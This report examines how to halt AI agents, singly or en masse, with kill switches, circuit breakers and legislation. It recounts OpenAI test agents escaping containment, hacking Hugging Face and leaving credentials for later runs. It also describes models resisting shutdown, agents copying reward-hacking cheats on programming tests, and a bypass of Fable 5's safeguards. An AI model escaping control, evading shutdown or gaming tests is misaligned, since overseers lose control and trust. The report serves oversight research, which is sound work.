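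OpenAI found out twelve days after its agents reached the internet and a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public account that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The later technical report adds that the alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI, and that nobody connected it with Hugging Face until the next day, when the two companies found the same credentials in their investigations. OpenAI also found that the agents had used four accounts on other services.

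A daily check could have missed most of the intrusion, because the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's log contained more than 17,000 events. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reported that most of the agents' actions failed, but their persistence made up for this.

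A time limit on each agent might not have helped, because the agents left messages and credentials on an internal service, where agents in other test runs found and used them. These would have remained there after a run was stopped, so any limit would have had to cover the whole test.

OpenAI had two earlier opportunities to prevent the attack. On 27 June it had a working alert, but the staff who could have stopped the test judged that they didn't need to. In a test of hacking ability, signs of hacking are easy to mistake for normal behaviour. On 5 July OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws it knew about. It restarted the tests two days later, and agents got out the following day through another flaw. A stricter restart rule might have required someone to show that the agents could no longer get out. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have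 prompted a faster response.

OpenAI took longer to stop everything than to stop the tests. It removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the family of experimental models involved, and two members of Congress cited the incident that day when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down one more version. Material left by earlier agents also remained usable. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found some of it and regained administrator access to an internal service.

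### Stopping an agent from outside the model

Unlike trains or timers, some AI models have acted to avoid being shut down in tests. To address this, Perez proposes putting the stop outside the model. Whoever controls the harness can end it, revoke its credentials or cut its connection, regardless of what the model writes. Yue's agent ignored typed orders but stopped once she ended its processes.

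This works well for an agent that runs in one place and uses only credentials its operator issued. It works less well if the agent has found other credentials, created accounts or started programs elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did. The operator then has to find all of them, and some may be on somebody else's machines. Perez points out that the developer, the company using the agent and the cloud provider may each be able to stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it.

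Someone also has to build the stop in advance and decide to use it. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, no person or mechanism stopped the system. When agents could have been stopped but weren't, it was mostly because the technical means were missing. Incident databases are not a representative sample, so these figures don't show how often stops fail in general.

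A stop that anyone can use creates a different danger. In one case Perez cites, a stranger changed a display name to match the owner's and ordered an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights, and the agent complied. An external control can check who is giving the order before it acts, without relying on the agent's judgement.

An agent's cooperation is still useful because an agent that stops when asked can first finish or reverse its current step, while a forced stop may interrupt it anywhere. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to test for this cooperation by inserting a stop request partway through a recorded task and letting the agent verify the request. The less an operator can rely on an agent to stop when asked, the more important it is to keep its unfinished work in a form that somebody can safely discard.

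## Halting many AI agents at once

A fault in one AI agent may be present in thousands of others, because many agents run on the same model. Agents that work together can also pick up bad behaviour from one another. Stopping agents one by one may be too slow, so researchers, regulators and legislators have proposed ways to stop many at once, as a trading halt stops a whole market.

### How cheating spreads between agents

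*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test was wrong and failed every correct solution. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. The instructions forbade code that recognised the test and returned the answer it expected. In many of the experiments, agents could open a shared file that showed their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it.

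Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. The rate was 94% when the file contained a teammate's accepted cheat and 4% when it contained only honest work. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code from six neighbours. One agent in each network followed orders to cheat in every round. In networks where the honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not explain all of the growth, because in a separate experiment some agents also cheated after seeing honest teammates fail.

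Cheating became less common once the example was no longer visible. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Pausing a group, deleting the cheat from the shared file and restarting with fresh contexts might therefore stop the spread, though Vaid did not test this.

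The results are good evidence that cheating can spread, but they don't show how often it starts in ordinary work. Every task was a programming problem with no honest way to pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. About 80% of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and models behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

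### What a market halt depends on

The American market-wide halt depends on a public price, a reference value to compare it with, a limited number of exchanges, legal authority over all of them, and an auction that restarts trading. Agents have some of these, mainly when one company supplies their model:

| What a market halt needs | Agents using one model provider | Agents in general |
|---|---|---|
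| A public price | Private counts of requests and safety alerts | No common measure |
| A reference value | The provider's own recent figures | None |
| Few venues | Yes, if the provider and a few cloud companies run the model | No |
| Authority over every venue | The provider can refuse service | Governments can reach some providers |
| A reopening procedure | Whatever the provider decides | None |

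A model provider can stop its customers' agents by refusing new requests, because an agent needs a reply from the model to choose each step. Programs the agents have already started may continue. The provider sees the agents' commands and whatever results the harness sends back, but not the bank accounts or databases that the agents are changing.

Nobody has this control over agents in general. Their owners use many providers, and some developers publish models that anyone can download and run privately. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, points out that when agents belong to many people and organisations, no one party may be able to see the state of the whole system. A halt at one provider may also just move the work to another, as orders for Procter & Gamble shares moved to other exchanges during the flash crash.

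### What to measure instead of price

No single number describes how a population of agents is behaving, as an index does for share prices. An operator would have to rely on partial measures:

| Measure | Possible false alarm | Harm it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | A sale or a month-end payment run | A leaked file |
| Rate of outside actions, such as emails | An unusually busy day | One destructive command |
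| Errors or failed tests | An outage at a website the agents use | Wrong work that passes the tests |
| Complaints | An unpopular price rise | Damage that nobody has noticed yet |
| Alerts from monitoring software | An authorised security test | Behaviour the software cannot recognise |

Each measure needs a reference value, which is hard to set when use is growing fast. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so a limit set at twice January's total activity could have halted the agents when nothing was wrong. Measuring activity per agent would avoid this, but would miss a fault that makes agents start thousands of copies of themselves.

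Even rare false alarms add up when checks are frequent. If an operator checks a measure every minute, and it crosses its threshold by chance once in 100,000 checks, it would cause about five false halts a year. Five such measures would cause about 26 if any one of them could trigger a halt. Requiring two to cross together would almost eliminate false halts if the measures were independent, but a busy day can raise spending, emails and complaints at once. This requirement would also miss harm that moves only one measure.

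Some harm doesn't show up in any of these measures. If agents quietly copy customer records to a stranger, spending and error rates may stay normal, and customers can't complain about a theft they don't know about.

A metric can even improve as agents behave worse. In Vaid's networks, the faulty test rejected honest code and accepted code that cheated. As the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30%, the failure rate would have fallen from about 89% to 70%, which would have looked like an improvement to an operator watching only that figure. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

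Monitoring alerts are the most direct measure. An automatic halt triggered by an alert would have stopped the test that OpenAI staff allowed to continue before the Hugging Face attack, but it would also have stopped any harmless test that set off the same alert.

### Circuit breakers for agent economies

The most detailed proposal is in *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They discuss markets in which agents trade with one another faster than people can follow, and warn that something like the 2010 flash crash could begin among agents and spread to the human economy.

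*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. The system might first raise the cost of transactions or slow down particular agents, and in the worst case it would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after the problem had been identified and, if necessary, contained.

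Responding in stages makes false alarms less disruptive, because a doubtful signal can slow agents down without stopping them. Slowing them also lowers r, the rate of harm in the exposure formula, while somebody investigates. But Tomašev and colleagues give no numerical thresholds, and somebody would have to decide in advance which activity is essential.

Their circuit breakers would operate in a controlled market, separate from the open internet, where every agent has a registered identity linked to a legal owner. This design provides the limited venues and the authority that don't exist for agents in general. But the researchers expect that, without deliberate action, agent economies will develop by accident and mix freely with the human economy.

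Financial trading is an easier case because prices, exchanges and trading halts already exist. Computer Weekly reported that in June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said the authorities were considering circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Seers (2026) quotes Breeden as saying that having a person involved in every agent's actions "is unlikely to be realistic". Breeden was concerned that agents might respond to the same trigger in the same way and make price swings worse. The Bank had said in April that it would test for such "herding", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

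Existing market halts would stop such a crash if prices fell far enough, whether or not AI caused it. A separate AI halt would add something only if it acted earlier or stopped AI trading while other trading continued. To stop only AI trading, exchanges would have to know which orders depend on the faulty model. EU trading firms must be able to identify the algorithm behind each order, but that doesn't necessarily show which outside model the algorithm uses.

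### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of a model it had released three days earlier. Fable was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and make the model find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off all users the same day.

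The episode shows that a provider can stop a widely used model within hours, and that the provider's records limit how selective the halt can be. This is an argument for the registered identities that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

Other parts of a workable halt were missing. The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) notes that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such reports. The authority came from export controls, and using them this way had no known precedent, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

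There was also no established way to reopen. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited an official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

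The benefit of the halt is doubtful. The report included one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and Anthropic found that all eight other models it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but if it is right, the halt did little to keep the capability from anyone.

The harm caused by halting the model is harder to judge. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but there seem to be no public figures for how the halt affected them, or for any effect on hospitals. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which probably reduced the disruption. Halting all of a provider's models would remove that fallback, and Anthropic's partners are building Claude into healthcare products and into systems that banks and airlines rely on.

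Whether to halt every agent depends on how many are faulty and how valuable the others' work is. Suppose 10,000 agents use the same model, and each faulty one does $50 of damage a minute. If each healthy agent's work is worth $1 a minute, a complete halt prevents more damage than it costs once about 200 agents are faulty. If the work is worth $20 a minute, the threshold is about 2,900. A fault that spreads can justify halting earlier. An operator that can identify the faulty agents should usually stop only those.

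Customers can reduce the disruption from a halt by preparing a replacement, but a second supplier helps only if its model doesn't share the fault that caused the halt. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation by an international body of financial authorities, proposes 12 non-binding practices for financial institutions. One covers dependence on outside AI suppliers, including concentration and business continuity.

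### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the US House of Representatives. Lieu's office cited the Hugging Face attack and the suspension of Fable, for which the government had to "awkwardly" use an export law (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It places duties on companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

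These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Department of Homeland Security must consider milder steps too, such as slowing the system down or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

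The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that at least one of these had occurred outside structured testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage
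- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

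The trigger based on deaths and damage is met only after harm that the halt should prevent, such as ten deaths, has happened. A price threshold, by contrast, halts a market automatically and can do so before most of the possible losses have occurred. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, losing $100 million would take about ten minutes, but the bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The Secretary might hear sooner from someone else, but would still have to establish what happened, consult two other officials and issue the order.

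The other three triggers require no damage, so the government could act on them earlier. But they depend on judging what a system was trying to do, which is much harder than reading a price. Taken literally, "loss of control" could include an agent that deletes one company's database against instructions. The bill requires a proportionate response, so the Secretary would not have to shut down the whole model in that case.

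It is unclear whether the bill would have covered either of the incidents its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began inside a structured test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the bill defines adversarial testing as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill is no easier to apply to the Fable case, because people found the way around Fable's safeguards and no known damage resulted.

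The bill also sets no conditions for restarting a system that caused a real incident, although it provides for appeals and for checks that the company has obeyed.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

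### Would anyone rush to beat a halt?

Just as traders may rush to sell before a halt, a company that expects to lose its agents might start urgent jobs early, which would push total activity closer to the threshold. It would have much more reason to hurry if the halt might last 19 days rather than the 15 minutes of a stock market halt.

Other companies might slow their agents down to stay below a spending limit, which would be useful and is partly what such a limit is for. But if errors or alerts can trigger a halt, staff have a reason to report fewer of them. Agents that know about the threshold might also report fewer, or skip checks to finish before a halt.

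Tomašev and colleagues recommend hiding the details of monitoring from agents so they can't game it. Secrecy might prevent a rush, but it would also make it harder for a hospital or bank to prepare for a halt.

There seems to be no direct evidence on how agents behave as a common halt approaches, though it would be fairly easy to collect. Researchers could give many groups of agents the same work and tell half of the groups that all their agents must stop when the group's spending reaches a limit. If those groups sped up as they neared the limit, and the other groups did not speed up at the same level of spending, that would be a magnet effect. The experiment could be repeated hundreds of times, whereas market halts are rare. It would not show how the people who run the agents would react, which matters because they decide when to start jobs and whether to switch providers.
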